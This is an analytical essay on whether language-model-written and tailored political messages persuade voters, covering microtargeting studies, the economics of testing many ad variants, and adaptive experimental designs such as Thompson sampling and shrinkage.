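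The same researchers tested political messages, with less success. They had ChatGPT write speeches about climate action that appealed to different moral values, such as fairness (which liberals tend to stress) and loyalty (which conservatives do). When people read all five speeches, matching the speech to the reader's values raised what they said they would donate to the politician by a couple of dollars. When 320 people each read only one speech, matching improved their ratings of it but had no detectable effect on the donation. Voters rarely see five versions of a speech, so the single-speech test is closer to a campaign.

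### Seeming persuasive and changing minds

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Most of the studies that find a gain ask people how persuasive an ad seems. The studies that find no gain measure whether a message changes people's opinions, by comparing their opinions after reading it with those of a control group or with their own opinions beforehand.

These measures can give opposite results. Suppose an ad promises to protect union jobs. A union member who already plans to vote for the candidate rates it 5 out of 5, while a small business owner rates it 2. The ad has no persuasive effect on the union member, so if it reassures the business owner even a little, it has had more effect on the owner despite the lower rating.

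Simchon and colleagues defend ratings by citing a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, in which ratings correlated at 0.41 with people's attitudes or intentions. Much of that correlation could come from people who agree with an ad and therefore rate it highly, whereas a campaign needs to know whether the ad with the higher average rating changes more minds. Carrella and colleagues acknowledge this objection and cite a study in which anti-vaping ads rated as more persuasive were followed by less interest in vaping much later. Ratings therefore probably contain some information about real effects, but not enough to show that a small difference in ratings would produce a difference in votes.

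In the 2023 experiment with GPT-4, participants noticed slightly when a message fit them, but the fit did not make them change their minds more. After giving their opinions, they said who would find the message most compelling. Those who had read a correctly tailored message were 4.3 points more likely than readers of the general one to answer that it would be someone somewhat similar to themselves. Researchers have begun to measure perceived persuasiveness and attitude change separately, as in *Sensed but Not Told* (November 2026).

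The choice of comparison matters at least as much. In Hackenburg and Margetts' averages, correct tailoring was 55 percent more persuasive than wrong tailoring but 22 percent less persuasive than no tailoring. Without the untailored group, the experiment would have looked like modest support for microtargeting. In *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey since extended to October 2025, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) call the results on microtargeting mixed. The mixed results look less puzzling given the differences in what each study measured and compared.

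### Phones and charities

In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write one-line ads for an invented phone, aimed either at people high in openness or at people high in neuroticism, a tendency to worry. Four hundred people each rated one ad by GPT-3.5 or by a human writer. Among those who saw GPT-3.5's ad for open people, open people rated the phone 4.14 out of 5, against 3.71 from everyone else, and also said they were more likely to buy it. The ad for worriers did no better among worriers. Their intention to buy was 3.77, against 4.15 for other people, a gap that could be due to chance.

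These figures compare different people who saw the same ad, so they may reflect how responsive those people are rather than how well the ad fits them. Someone who is open to new experiences may be keener on a new phone whatever the ad says.

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, measured behaviour, although the stakes were tiny. Participants received a ten-cent bonus, which they could keep or divide among six cancer charities. Each charity had a post of up to 280 characters. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. In each set, one post was general, one was tailored to the reader's age group, sex, politics and religiosity, and one was tailored to somebody who differed on all four.

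The first experiment, with 658 people, found no significant gain from tailoring over general posts. In the second, 642 people gave each tailored post 13.7 percent of their bonus on average and each general post 11.1 percent, a gain of almost a quarter. GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both experiments, but the participants and the human-written posts were different. Academically trained writers wrote the human posts in the first experiment. In the second, ordinary Americans wrote for people like themselves and competed for a $10 prize. The gain is an average over human and machine posts, so part of it may come from the human writers, and the rest may be chance.

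The ratings add to the doubt, because readers in the second experiment scored GPT-4.5's tailored posts at 4.93 out of 7 and its general posts at 4.94. Tailored posts raised more in donations but weren't rated higher, the reverse of what happened with the climate speeches. The donations also came out of a fixed ten cents, so a charity with a better post gained partly at the expense of the others. A campaign can't assume that the same post, shown alone, would have raised as much extra money.

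Tailoring to the wrong traits had clearer effects. In the first experiment, posts written for the wrong kind of person raised less money. In both experiments, readers rated GPT-4.5's mistargeted posts lower, at 4.55 in the second, while ratings of mistargeted human posts did not fall significantly. GPT-4.5 may have relied more on the profile than the human writers did, which would make a mistake easier to notice. However, the researchers reversed all four traits at once, whereas an error in a voter list more often affects one.

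### Would a 2026 model do better?

All the tailoring experiments above used models that are now old, and none used a model released in 2026. Simchon's group used GPT-3 and an early 2023 version of ChatGPT, the experiments on opinion change used GPT-4, and the donation study, the most recent, used GPT-4.5. Meguellati and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 over models that were still changing during their study.

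Newer models have improved the general message that a tailored one has to beat. GPT-3.5's phone ads tied with the human ones, winning 51 percent of people's choices. In a second experiment, Meguellati and colleagues used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 to make ads with general techniques such as expert endorsement, without any information about the viewer. Eight hundred people each chose between one of these ads and a human-made one, and 59 percent preferred the AI-made ad. The experiment also included AI-generated pictures, so the models' writing doesn't explain the whole result. Still, a campaign with a better general ad has less to gain from tailoring.

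The evidence from conversations with models is similar. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that personalisation increased persuasion less than training a model specifically to persuade or giving it better instructions did.

*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) does report a gain in a different setting, finding that replies to hateful posts can work better when they take account of the context. Someone replying to a post has something specific to answer, unlike a campaign that writes to a stranger based on her age and party.

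The best reason to expect more from newer models is that they may know more about voters. When Hackenburg and Margetts ran their experiment, an evaluation of nine models had found that none accurately reproduced the opinions of 22 American demographic groups. A 2026 model might well do better, and might choose different arguments for different readers instead of changing the tone, as GPT-4 did. Repeating the 2023 experiment with GPT-6 Astra would cost under $1,000 in model fees at OpenAI's listed prices, although paying thousands of respondents would cost much more. Until somebody does so, a campaign has little reason to expect a tailored text to beat the same model's general one by much.

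### Guessing who the reader is

In most of these experiments, participants told the researchers about themselves. A campaign has to guess most traits that are not on the voter file.

Models can make some of these guesses from what people write. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o texts by 3,511 members of the debating website Debate.org who had said whether they were Republicans or Democrats. They also used comments by 1,992 Reddit users, whom they classed by whether other members of a conservative or a Democratic forum regularly upvoted their comments. They measured accuracy with F1, which is 1 for perfect guesses and 0.5 for coin tosses. With two groups of about equal size, F1 is close to the share of correct guesses.

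GPT-4o scored 0.65 on Debate.org and 0.62 on Reddit when it guessed a person's party from a single text. The researchers then took only texts from categories other than politics, combined the guesses for each person, and kept those in which the model reported the most confidence. This raised the score to 0.69 on Debate.org and 0.80 on Reddit. On Debate.org, texts about religion revealed a writer's party almost as well as texts about politics, while texts about sports, music and fashion revealed much less.

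In the union appeal example, tailoring stopped gaining votes once a quarter of the list was misclassified. On the same figures, a campaign loses 0.08 points per person reached by tailoring if its model is right 65 percent of the time, and gains 0.04 points, or 80 votes from 200,000 people, if the model is right 80 percent of the time.

A campaign could do better by tailoring messages only for voters the model is confident about and sending everyone else the general message, which costs nothing extra because the campaign needs it anyway. GPT-4o's least confident guesses about single texts were about as good as chance, while its most confident ones scored above 0.8. But the gain would come from fewer people, and the campaign would first have to check that the model's confidence is as reliable for its own voters as it was for Lee's debaters.

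A campaign would probably find it harder to infer voters' party from their posts than Lee and colleagues did. Their study included no independents, and its Reddit users were partisans whose comments fellow partisans liked. Undecided voters, whom a persuasion campaign most wants to reach, probably reveal less about their politics in what they write. Many people also post under invented names, so a campaign would have to work out which account belongs to which person on the voter file. Where that file already lists party registration, the campaign would mostly learn what it already knows. Voter files don't record personality, however. Simchon and colleagues cite research in which software with access to 300 of a person's Facebook likes judged their personality more accurately than their spouse did, but campaigns don't normally have a voter's likes.

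## How much does a campaign gain by testing more variants?

A campaign that tailors nothing can still profit from cheap variants by testing them and showing everybody the winner.

The value of testing depends on how much the variants' average effects differ. In the earlier example, videos A and B have nearly equal average effects, so testing adds only 0.025 points over picking one at random. If one video instead moved everybody by 0.8 points and the other moved everybody by 0.2, testing would raise the expected effect from 0.5 points to 0.8.

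### How much real ads differ

In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (2024), Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues measured those differences in 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had commissioned in 2018 and 2020. The campaigns tested 617 video ads on more than 500,000 people through Swayable, a company that sells such tests. In each experiment, some people watched one of the campaign's ads and others watched a public service announcement on a topic such as texting while driving. Everyone then rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate from 0 to 10, and the researchers converted the ratings to a 100-point scale.

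The archive contains every candidate ad test that Swayable ran in this period, including the disappointing ones, whereas the studies that campaigns choose to publish may be a biased selection. Four of the eight authors have a financial interest in Swayable, and the paper recommends buying more tests, but the company's agreement let the academic authors publish whatever they found.

| Effects in percentage points | Average effect of an ad | Standard deviation of true effects | The same, among ads in one experiment |
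|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 2020, races below the presidency | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2020, presidency | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The standard deviations describe how much the ads' true effects vary. Measured effects vary more because each ad had only a few hundred viewers, so the researchers estimated how much of the variation was due to chance and removed it. The article gives the first standard deviation as 1.5 points in two places, but *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects it to 1.4.

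Hewitt and colleagues summarise the table by the spread of effects, which is the standard deviation divided by the average effect, and estimate it at 0.51. If effects follow a bell curve, about one ad in six is at least 50% more persuasive than average.

This number is uncertain. For the 2020 races below the presidency, the 95 percent interval for the standard deviation runs from 0 to 0.85 points, so those ads may hardly have differed. A campaign also chooses among its own ads, tested on the same people at the same time. The last column is closer to that situation and implies a standard deviation between 0.4 and 0.5 points.

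Campaigns would have little need for tests if they could recognise a good ad by looking at it. Hewitt and colleagues had research assistants code each ad for features that scholars or consultants consider important, such as a negative tone, an appeal to anger, new facts about the candidate or a testimonial from an ordinary person. They then looked for features associated with stronger effects in every set of elections, and found one in 39 attempts. Pushier ads improved candidates' ratings more in both sets of 2020 races, but the pattern didn't hold for vote choice. Ads that mentioned facts about the candidate did better in 2018 and in the lesser races of 2020, but not in the presidential race. Together, the main theories explained at most 39 percent of the differences in effects on vote choice in any set of elections, and in one set they explained nothing.

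Expensive-looking ads had no consistent advantage either. This is encouraging for campaigns that want to make cheap ads, but the archive includes only ads that a campaign thought were good enough to pay to test.

### What testing is worth to a Senate campaign

Hewitt and colleagues used these results to simulate a competitive Senate race. They assumed that an average ad gains one vote for every $200 of airtime, a figure from earlier research on television advertising. In the simulation, each ad cost $15,000 to make and each test respondent cost $2.50. Each run drew true effects for a few ads, added the sampling error of a real test, and picked the ad with the highest measured effect. The campaign then spent the rest of its money airing that ad. The researchers repeated this 10,000 times for each combination of number of ads and number of respondents to find the one that gained the most votes.

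At a spread of 0.51, the best plan devoted about 10 to 13 percent of the media budget to making and testing ads. The share was between 13 and 17 percent at double that spread, and zero when all ads were nearly equal. Testing added 1,581 votes to the roughly 5,000 that a campaign with $1 million would otherwise have gained, an increase of 32 percent. For a campaign with $5 million, it added 15,197 votes to roughly 25,000, an increase of 61 percent.

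Richer campaigns benefit more from testing because the cost of a test doesn't depend on how many voters later see the winning ad. A campaign with $500,000 and one with $5 million pay the same to find an ad that is 50 percent better, but the richer campaign then shows it to about ten times as many people. It can also afford to test more ads on more respondents. In the simulation, well-financed campaigns paid about $50 less per vote than small ones. Hewitt and colleagues call this troubling for democracy because it increases the influence of money.

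The simulation assumes that if one ad does twice as well as another in a survey, it will also gain twice as many votes per dollar on the air. Nobody had tested this assumption when the paper was written.

### The rule for picking a winner

A short formula gives nearly the same results as the simulation and makes it easier to see what language models change:

winner's expected effect = μ + τ × r × m(k)

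μ is the average effect of the variants, τ is the standard deviation of their true effects, and k is the number of variants tested. The other two terms represent the advantage of having many variants to choose from and the quality of the test.

If a test always finds the best variant, that variant's advantage over the average depends on how many the campaign tries, just as the tallest of a hundred people is usually taller than the tallest of two. The term m(k) is the expected advantage in standard deviations, assuming that effects follow a bell curve. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. Exact values need a table or a computer, but *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a close approximation, (0.2069 × ln(ln k) + 0.942)⁴. The double logarithm means m(k) grows very slowly.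 Going from two variants to ten adds almost one standard deviation, while going from a hundred to a thousand adds less than three quarters of one.

Real tests measure effects with some error. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 20 points and 500 people see each variant, a variant's measured effect typically differs from its true effect by s = 20 ÷ √500, or 0.89 points. Error in the control group doesn't change the variants' ranking, because it shifts all the estimates equally.

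Because of this error, the measured effects vary more than the true ones. Their standard deviation is √(τ² + s²), so the winner's measured lead over the average is m(k) × √(τ² + s²). Part of that lead is luck. The real part is on average a share τ² ÷ (τ² + s²), and multiplying the two expressions gives τ × r × m(k), where

r = τ ÷ √(τ² + s²)

The term r is the correlation between measured and true effects. It is 1 for a perfect test and close to 0 for a test with very few participants.

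Suppose a campaign tests ten variants on 500 people each, and the average effect is 1.4 points, roughly the average of the three sets of elections above. A spread of 0.51 makes τ about 0.71, and r is then 0.62. On average, the winner appears to move opinion by 3.2 points, but its true effect is only 2.1. It is still the right ad to run, since that is 50% more than the average variant, but a consultant who promises the client 3.2 points will overstate the effect by about 1.1 points.

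The next table uses the same average and spread. In one column the campaign adds respondents whenever it adds variants, and in the other it divides a fixed pool of 25,000 respondents among the variants.

| Variants tested | m(k) | Winner's true effect with 2,500 people per variant | Winner's true effect with 25,000 people in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.75 | 1.79 |
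| 10 | 1.54 | 2.36 | 2.36 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 2.67 | 2.45 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.96 | 2.28 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.42 | 1.81 |

With a fixed pool of respondents, the campaign does worse testing a hundred variants than thirty, and testing a thousand is hardly better than testing two. With a thousand variants, each has only 25 viewers, so the winner is determined mostly by chance. Keeping 2,500 people per variant avoids this, but testing a thousand variants that way would take 2.5 million respondents and cost $6.25 million.

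The rule doesn't require the winner's lead to be statistically significant. Claiming that two ads differ takes strong evidence, but a campaign has to run one of them anyway, and the ad with the higher measured effect is the better bet even if the difference is small. *Test & Roll* (2018) works out the best test size for a business that compares two variants and gives the rest of its customers the one that did better. If the audience is small, that size is often far smaller than a conventional significance test requires. It is also smaller when the variants are likely to differ a lot, because a small test then picks the right one more often.

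In 1972, long before political campaigns applied the idea, the marketing scholar Irwin Gross argued that advertisers should spend less on media and more on getting several agencies to compete with different ads. Krieger, Lodish and Hu (2016), in *An Integrated Procedure to Pretest and Select Advertising Campaigns for TV*, applied a similar model to consumer brands and concluded that companies test too few campaigns. Their figures for how much campaigns differ came from the guesses of only nine marketing executives, though the conclusion held over a range of assumptions. When each paper came out, an advertiser had to pay for every additional ad, and language and video models have since reduced that cost.

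### If variants cost nothing to make

The formula can show how a campaign should respond to that change. The following calculation is an illustration and inherits the simulation's assumptions. A campaign has $1 million and pays $200 per vote with an average ad, so

votes = (budget − cost of making and testing) ÷ $200 × (1 + spread × r × m(k))

Testing costs $2.50 per respondent. The average effect in the survey is 1.4 points, and answers vary by 20 points after the researchers adjust for each person's party and other traits. The table shows the plan that gains the most votes.

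| Spread of effects | Cost of one variant | Variants tested | Respondents | Share of budget for making and testing | Votes gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | $15,000 | 6 | 15,000 | 13% | 6,820 |
| 0.51 | $0 | 30 | 33,000 | 8% | 8,240 |
| 0.2 | $15,000 | 3 | 11,000 | 7% | 5,150 |
| 0.2 | $0 | 9 | 19,000 | 5% | 5,530 |

A campaign that ran one untested ad would gain 4,925 votes if the ad cost $15,000 and 5,000 if it cost nothing.

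At a spread of 0.51, free production lets the campaign test five times as many variants while cutting the total cost of making and testing them from $127,500 to $82,500, even though spending on respondents rises from $37,500 to $82,500. The campaign gains about 1,420 votes, an increase of 21 percent. It would get roughly half of that gain by keeping the same six ads and the same test and putting the $90,000 it saves on production into airtime. The other half comes from testing more variants on more people.

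The result depends on how much the answers vary. The formula gives 6,820 votes if they vary by 20 points and about 6,550 if they vary by 30, compared with 6,581 in the published simulation. At 30 points, free production raises the best number of variants to about 20 and the votes to about 7,630.

The gain depends far more on the spread in the variants' effects. If variants differ by only 0.2 of their average effect, free production gains 380 votes instead of 1,420, and about two thirds of the 380 come from the saved money. At this spread, no plan gets far above the 5,000 votes that one free, untested ad would gain. A campaign that produced thirty near-copies of one ad would have a spread this small.

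A campaign doesn't know the spread in advance, and the *Online Appendix* to the article by Hewitt and colleagues shows that people who have seen only a few ad tests can easily misjudge it. Underestimating the spread loses more votes than overestimating it. In the free-production example, a campaign that plans for a spread of 0.51 tests thirty variants on 33,000 respondents. If the true spread is 0.2, it gains about 5,380 votes, 150 fewer than with the best plan. The opposite mistake loses about 400 votes, and not testing at all, in the belief that all ads are alike, loses over 3,200. Underestimating is also worse in the published simulation, in which ads still cost $15,000.

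In the calculation, the campaign makes more variants of the same ad and has little reason to buy more kinds of ads. Companies that advertise on Facebook have behaved similarly. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a field experiment in which some advertisers received text suggestions from a better model than others. Those with the better model averaged 19.9 variations each, compared with 16.8 for the others, but ran the same number of separate ads. They also got more clicks from the same number of showings. Most of these advertisers presumably sell products, and clicks are easy to count, so the experiment is weak evidence about votes.

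### Smaller campaigns gain relatively more

In the simulation by Hewitt and colleagues, rich campaigns had an advantage partly because ads were expensive to make. Making six ads at $15,000 each takes 18 percent of a $500,000 budget before any testing, but under 2 percent of a $5 million budget. The same calculation for three budgets, at a spread of 0.51, shows that free production removes this disadvantage for smaller campaigns.

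| Budget | Votes if a variant costs $15,000 | Cost per vote | Votes if a variant costs nothing | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 3,030 | $165 | 3,860 | $130 |
| $1 million | 6,820 | $147 | 8,240 | $121 |
| $5 million | 42,090 | $119 | 47,160 | $106 |

The smallest campaign gains 27 percent more votes and the largest gains 12 percent more. The gap in cost per vote between them falls from $46, close to the published $50, to $24. The largest campaign still gains more votes in absolute terms and can still spread the cost of a test over more viewers. The calculation also assumes that the last dollar of airtime buys as many votes as the first. This probably overstates the votes large campaigns gain, since voters who have seen an ad many times are unlikely to respond much to another showing.

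Free production can make testing worthwhile for very small campaigns. A campaign with $120,000 gains 525 votes by running one untested ad that costs $15,000 to make. If it makes a second ad and tests both, it gains at most about 518 votes, so testing isn't worthwhile. If variants are free, the campaign does best with about ten variants and 4,500 respondents, and gains about 800 votes. Cheap variants therefore weaken the paper's warning that testing mainly helps rich campaigns, if small campaigns can find enough people to test on.

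### Do machine-written variants differ enough?

All of these gains assume that machine-made variants differ from one another as much as the 617 ads in the archive did, which is far from certain. Different campaigns and consultants made those ads, and each campaign had already judged its ads worth testing. If a model writes thirty scripts from one brief, they may differ very little.

*Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest early measurement of how well language models persuade. In spring 2024, 24 models each wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten policy issues, such as work requirements for Medicaid, for a total of 720 messages. Nearly 26,000 Americans took part, and those who read a message by a model of average size moved 5.8 points towards the message's position.

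The researchers found that effects had a standard deviation of 1.0 points between models, 2.3 points between issues and 3.4 points between individual messages after adjusting for model and issue. The last figure is the relevant one for a campaign that has already chosen its issue and model. Dividing it by the average effect gives a spread of 0.59, slightly more than among the professional ads.

But some of that spread is useless to a campaign, because the 24 models included very small ones that often wrote incoherent or off-topic text. The researchers gave each message one point each for being legible, staying on topic and arguing for the right side. They estimated that models averaging 2 points or fewer persuaded nobody, while the leading models of the time, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, had perfect scores.

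Failures like these raise the standard deviation without making the best message any better. Suppose nine of ten messages have an effect of 6 points and the tenth, which is gibberish, has none. The average is 5.4 points and the standard deviation is 1.8, so the formula gives an expected effect of 8.2 points for the best of ten. The best message actually has an effect of 6 points, and a campaign could have found one that good by reading the messages. A campaign that uses a strong model gets few such failures, so the spread among its messages is probably narrower than 0.59.

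The prompts had the opposite effect. Each model got three instructions to write a persuasive message of about 200 words, and these differed only in wording. They didn't vary the argument, speaker or tone, and a campaign that did would presumably get a wider range. The study therefore gives a rough figure for 2024 models, with errors in both directions. Its messages were also arguments about policy, and opinions on policy move more easily than votes.

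O'Connor and colleagues (1996), in *The Value of Competition Among Agencies in Developing Ad Campaigns*, revisited Gross's model with data on how consumers responded to product ads. The effects were skewed rather than bell-shaped, and in the simulations this strengthened the case for making several ads and choosing among them. The formula understates the gain from testing many political ads if a few are exceptional successes, and overstates it if the unusual cases are mostly failures.

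Newer evidence suggests that AI tools raise the average more than the spread. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies that directly compared messages by models and by people. The difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of models, with a 95 percent interval from 0.05 in favour of people to 0.09 in favour of models. So a campaign that replaces human writers with models shouldn't expect a worse average message. The results varied a lot between studies, partly by chance and partly because the topics, models and human writers differed, so this variation doesn't show how much one model's variants differ.

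*Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Visual Content in Digital Advertising* provides more direct evidence from a live campaign for a company that sells outdoor activities. It describes a system that combined an image generator with two networks, which predicted how many people would click on each picture and whether it suited the brand. The system's pictures drew more clicks on average than a professional designer's, and their results varied less. The paper presents this consistency as an advantage, which it is for a company that runs whatever the system produces, but a company that tests its ads and keeps only the best gains less from testing when their results vary less.

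The formula shows how large that loss can be. Suppose a designer's ads have an average effect of 1 point and a standard deviation of 0.51, while a machine's have an average of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. With perfect tests, the best of ten ads has an effect of about 1.8 points for the designer and about 1.6 for the machine. The machine needs more than fifty ads to match the designer's best. Even if those ads are free to make, the campaign has to test them all.

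Some of the newest systems search for better variants instead of sampling at random. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026), a language model receives an existing ad and writes five variants meant to do better. A second model, trained to predict performance, ranks them. The language model uses this ranking to write five more, and the second model ranks all ten before any person sees them. If the predictions are accurate, this raises the average quality of the variants that reach a real test. But every variant derives from one ad, and the second round imitates the top-ranked variants from the first, so the final set may be less varied than one written from ten separate ideas.

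A campaign can also widen the range deliberately, for example by using several models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that the leading models differ in how persuasive they are in conversations, although the differences between models in single messages were small in 2024. Asking for different arguments probably matters more. When Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-4 a reader's whole profile, it changed the wording but kept essentially the same argument, and it may well do the same when a campaign only asks for another version.

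Variants with different arguments cost money because somebody has to check the facts and approve each one. The calculation suggests that they are worth paying for. If editing and approval cost $500 per variant, a campaign with $1 million does best with about 24 variants at a spread of 0.51 and gains about 8,120 votes. If the variants were free, it would do best with 30 and gain about 8,240. Free rewordings with a spread of 0.2 would gain it only 5,530 votes.

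## What does it cost to find out which variant works?

In the calculation with free variants, the $1 million campaign spent its entire testing budget of $82,500 on human respondents. A language model can write a thirtieth variant for a few cents, but the campaign needs about 1,100 people, at $2.50 each, to find out how good it is.

The number of people a test needs depends on how small a difference the campaign wants to detect. Suppose the true effects of two ads differ by half a percentage point, and people's answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, mostly for reasons that have nothing to do with the ads. Researchers usually want a test that detects a real difference 80 percent of the time (its power) and raises a false alarm only 5 percent of the time when the ads are equally good. The formula is

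people per ad = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and 0.84 from the 80 percent power. This gives about 25,000 people per ad, at a cost of some $63,000 per ad or $125,000 for the pair. Because the difference is squared, detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many people. If answers varied by 30 points, as they may when the researchers don't adjust for each person's party and earlier opinions, the test would need about 56,000 people per ad.

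The state legislative candidate from the earlier example wants to reach 200,000 voters. Meeting this standard when comparing two ads would require answers from 50,000 people, a quarter of that audience, and most of the audience would never answer. The candidate would have to recruit people from outside the district or accept a rougher test.

A rougher test is usually the better choice, because the campaign has to run one of the two ads anyway. If the better ad gains 1,000 more votes than the other among 200,000 viewers, choosing by coin toss gains 500 of them on average. The table shows how many more votes a test gains.

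| People per ad | Cost of testing both ads | Chance of picking the better ad | Votes gained over a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $2,500 | 65% | 150 |
| 2,500 | $12,500 | 81% | 310 |
| 10,000 | $50,000 | 96% | 460 |
| 25,000 | $125,000 | 99.7% | 500 |

Testing each ad on its first 500 people costs about $16 per extra vote. Expanding the test from 2,500 to 25,000 people per ad costs about $600 per extra vote, five times what the candidate spends to gain a vote by paying to show ads to more voters.

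### The winner looks better than it is

Suppose two messages each persuade exactly half of the people who read them. A different person reads each message, and a third person reads one of the two, chosen by coin toss. *Errata for Adaptive Experimental Design*, a list of corrections to a paper on testing methods, points out that the message that comes out ahead will, on average, appear to persuade 75 percent of its readers.

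Larger tests reduce this overestimate, and more variants increase it. The table again uses the fixed pool of 25,000 respondents, with an average effect of 1.4 points and a standard deviation of true effects of 0.71.

| Variants | People per variant | Winner's measured effect | Winner's true effect | Share of its lead that is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,500 | 2.66 | 2.36 | 76% |
| 30 | 833 | 3.43 | 2.45 | 52% |
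| 100 | 250 | 5.05 | 2.28 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 25 | 14.56 | 1.81 | 3% |

A campaign that tests a thousand variants this way will pick an ad that is only a little better than average and think it has ten times the usual effect.

The cheapest remedy is shrinkage, which moves every measured effect towards the average of all the variants and keeps only the part of the lead that is likely to be real:

corrected effect = average + τ² ÷ (τ² + s²) × (measured effect − average)

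τ is again the standard deviation of the true effects, and s is the test's typical error. In the earlier test of ten variants on 500 people each, the fraction is 0.39, so shrinkage lowers the estimate of the winner's effect from the measured 3.2 points to 2.1.

Shrinkage lowers the winning variant's forecast, but it can change which variant wins only if some variants had more viewers than others. Suppose one ad has a measured effect of 4 points among 200 people and another has 3 points among 2,000. The corrected effects are 1.9 and 2.5 points, so the campaign should run the second ad. Tailored campaigns need this correction most, because they choose a separate winner for each group of voters based on few answers.

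Shrinkage requires an estimate of τ. A campaign can get one from its own test by subtracting s² from the variance of the measured effects, but with only ten variants the result may be far off, and an archive of past tests is a better guide. The campaign can instead test the winner again on new people, as Tappin and colleagues did with their tailored ads, and pay for the extra respondents.

### Moving respondents away from weak variants

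A test that splits respondents equally among ten variants uses nine tenths of them on variants the campaign won't run. An adaptive test sends fewer people to the weak variants as the answers arrive. Offer-Westort, Coppock and Green (2021), in *Adaptive Experimental Design*, explain a common procedure called Thompson sampling, after the statistician who proposed it in 1933. For a yes-or-no answer, such as whether someone would vote for a proposal, it works like this:

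1. Show each variant to an equal share of a first batch of people.
2. For each variant, work out which success rates are plausible given the answers so far. Three successes in ten tries suggest a rate somewhere around a third, and the range narrows as more answers arrive.
3. Draw one plausible rate at random for every variant and note which is highest. Repeat this thousands of times. The share of draws that a variant wins is its probability of being the best.
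4. Divide the next batch among the variants in proportion to those probabilities, then go back to step 2.

The first batch shouldn't be tiny. If it has only two people, and one says yes to variant A while the other says no to variant B, A has a five in six probability of being better, and the procedure would assign A to five sixths of the next batch.

Offer-Westort and colleagues simulated tests of nine variants on 1,000 people, in ten batches of 100, and repeated each simulation 10,000 times.

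| True success rates | Adaptive test finds the best | Equal split finds the best |
|---|---|---|
| One variant at 20%, eight at 10% | 97% | 91% |
| One at 20%, one at 18%, seven at 10% | 72% | 64% |
| One at 11%, eight at 10% | 19% | 18% |

Guessing would find the best variant 11 percent of the time. Where one variant was clearly best, the adaptive test also measured its success rate more precisely than an equal split did, and an equal split would have needed about twice as many people to be as precise. Where no variant stood out, the adaptive test measured the best one less precisely than an equal split did, because it had sent more people to variants that did well early by chance.

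Political ads differ much less than the variants in the first row. If one ad beats the others by one point and answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, it leads by 0.05 standard deviations. In the simulation, the clear winner in the first row led by about 0.28, and the best variant in the last row led by 0.03. For an adaptive test of nine ads to have as good a chance of finding the best one as in the first row, a campaign would need about 32,000 respondents instead of 1,000. With a few thousand, it should expect a small gain.

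The same researchers tried the method on the wording of ballot measures, which is close to what a campaign does with text. In June 2018 they showed each of 1,000 people one of ten versions of a minimum wage proposal and one of eight versions of a right-to-work law, which bans compulsory union membership or fees. One right-to-work wording, which began by promising to protect life, liberty and property, outperformed the others, and the method assigned it to 721 of the respondents. No minimum wage wording stood out, and the leading one had only a 22 percent probability of being the best. In simulations based on these results, the adaptive method found the best right-to-work wording 65 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for an equal split. For the minimum wage, the figures were 47 and 36 percent.

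Another version of the method also keeps a control group about as large as the group seeing the leading variant, because a campaign needs both groups to be large to measure an ad's effect and not only its rank. Offer-Westort and colleagues used it to compare five ways of getting people to answer factual questions about the economy correctly. Among 1,258 Republicans, 552 saw the leading treatment and 493 were in the control group. The estimated effect had a standard error of 1.7 points, compared with 2.5 in simulations of an equal split. An equal split would have needed more than twice as many people to reach 1.7.

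Campaigns can get much of this benefit without special software. In the simulations, precision improved most when a test went from one batch to two. A campaign with ten variants and 5,000 respondents could show each variant to 250 people, keep the best three, and divide the remaining 2,500 people among them. Each finalist would then have about 1,080 viewers, instead of the 500 it would get from an even split. Giving all ten variants that many viewers would cost $27,000 instead of $12,500. However, the best variant may do poorly by chance in the first round and be dropped.

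Thompson sampling is also designed both to find the best variant and to show it to as many people as possible during the test. The second aim makes sense when the people in the test are the voters the campaign wants to persuade, but not when they are paid respondents. Kasy and Sautmann's *Adaptive experiments for policy research* proposes a design aimed only at finding the best option. It sets each variant's share of the next batch in proportion to p × (1 − p), where p is the variant's probability of being best, instead of in proportion to p. If one variant has a 90 percent probability and its only rival has 10 percent, Thompson sampling gives the leader nine tenths of the next batch, while this rule gives each of them half, which identifies the better variant sooner.

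Adaptive tests become less reliable when opinion changes during the test. If a candidate's support rises by two points after a debate, the leading ad gets most of the credit because most of the later respondents see it. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Adaptive Experimental Design*, a guide from a network of researchers who run field experiments, suggests splitting some people equally among the ads in every period and weighting each answer by how unlikely the person was to see that ad. Someone who had a one in ten chance of seeing an ad then counts five times as much as someone who had a one in two chance. Without such weights, adaptive tests also tend to underrate variants, because an ad that gets unlucky early answers is shown to few people afterward and its score stays low.

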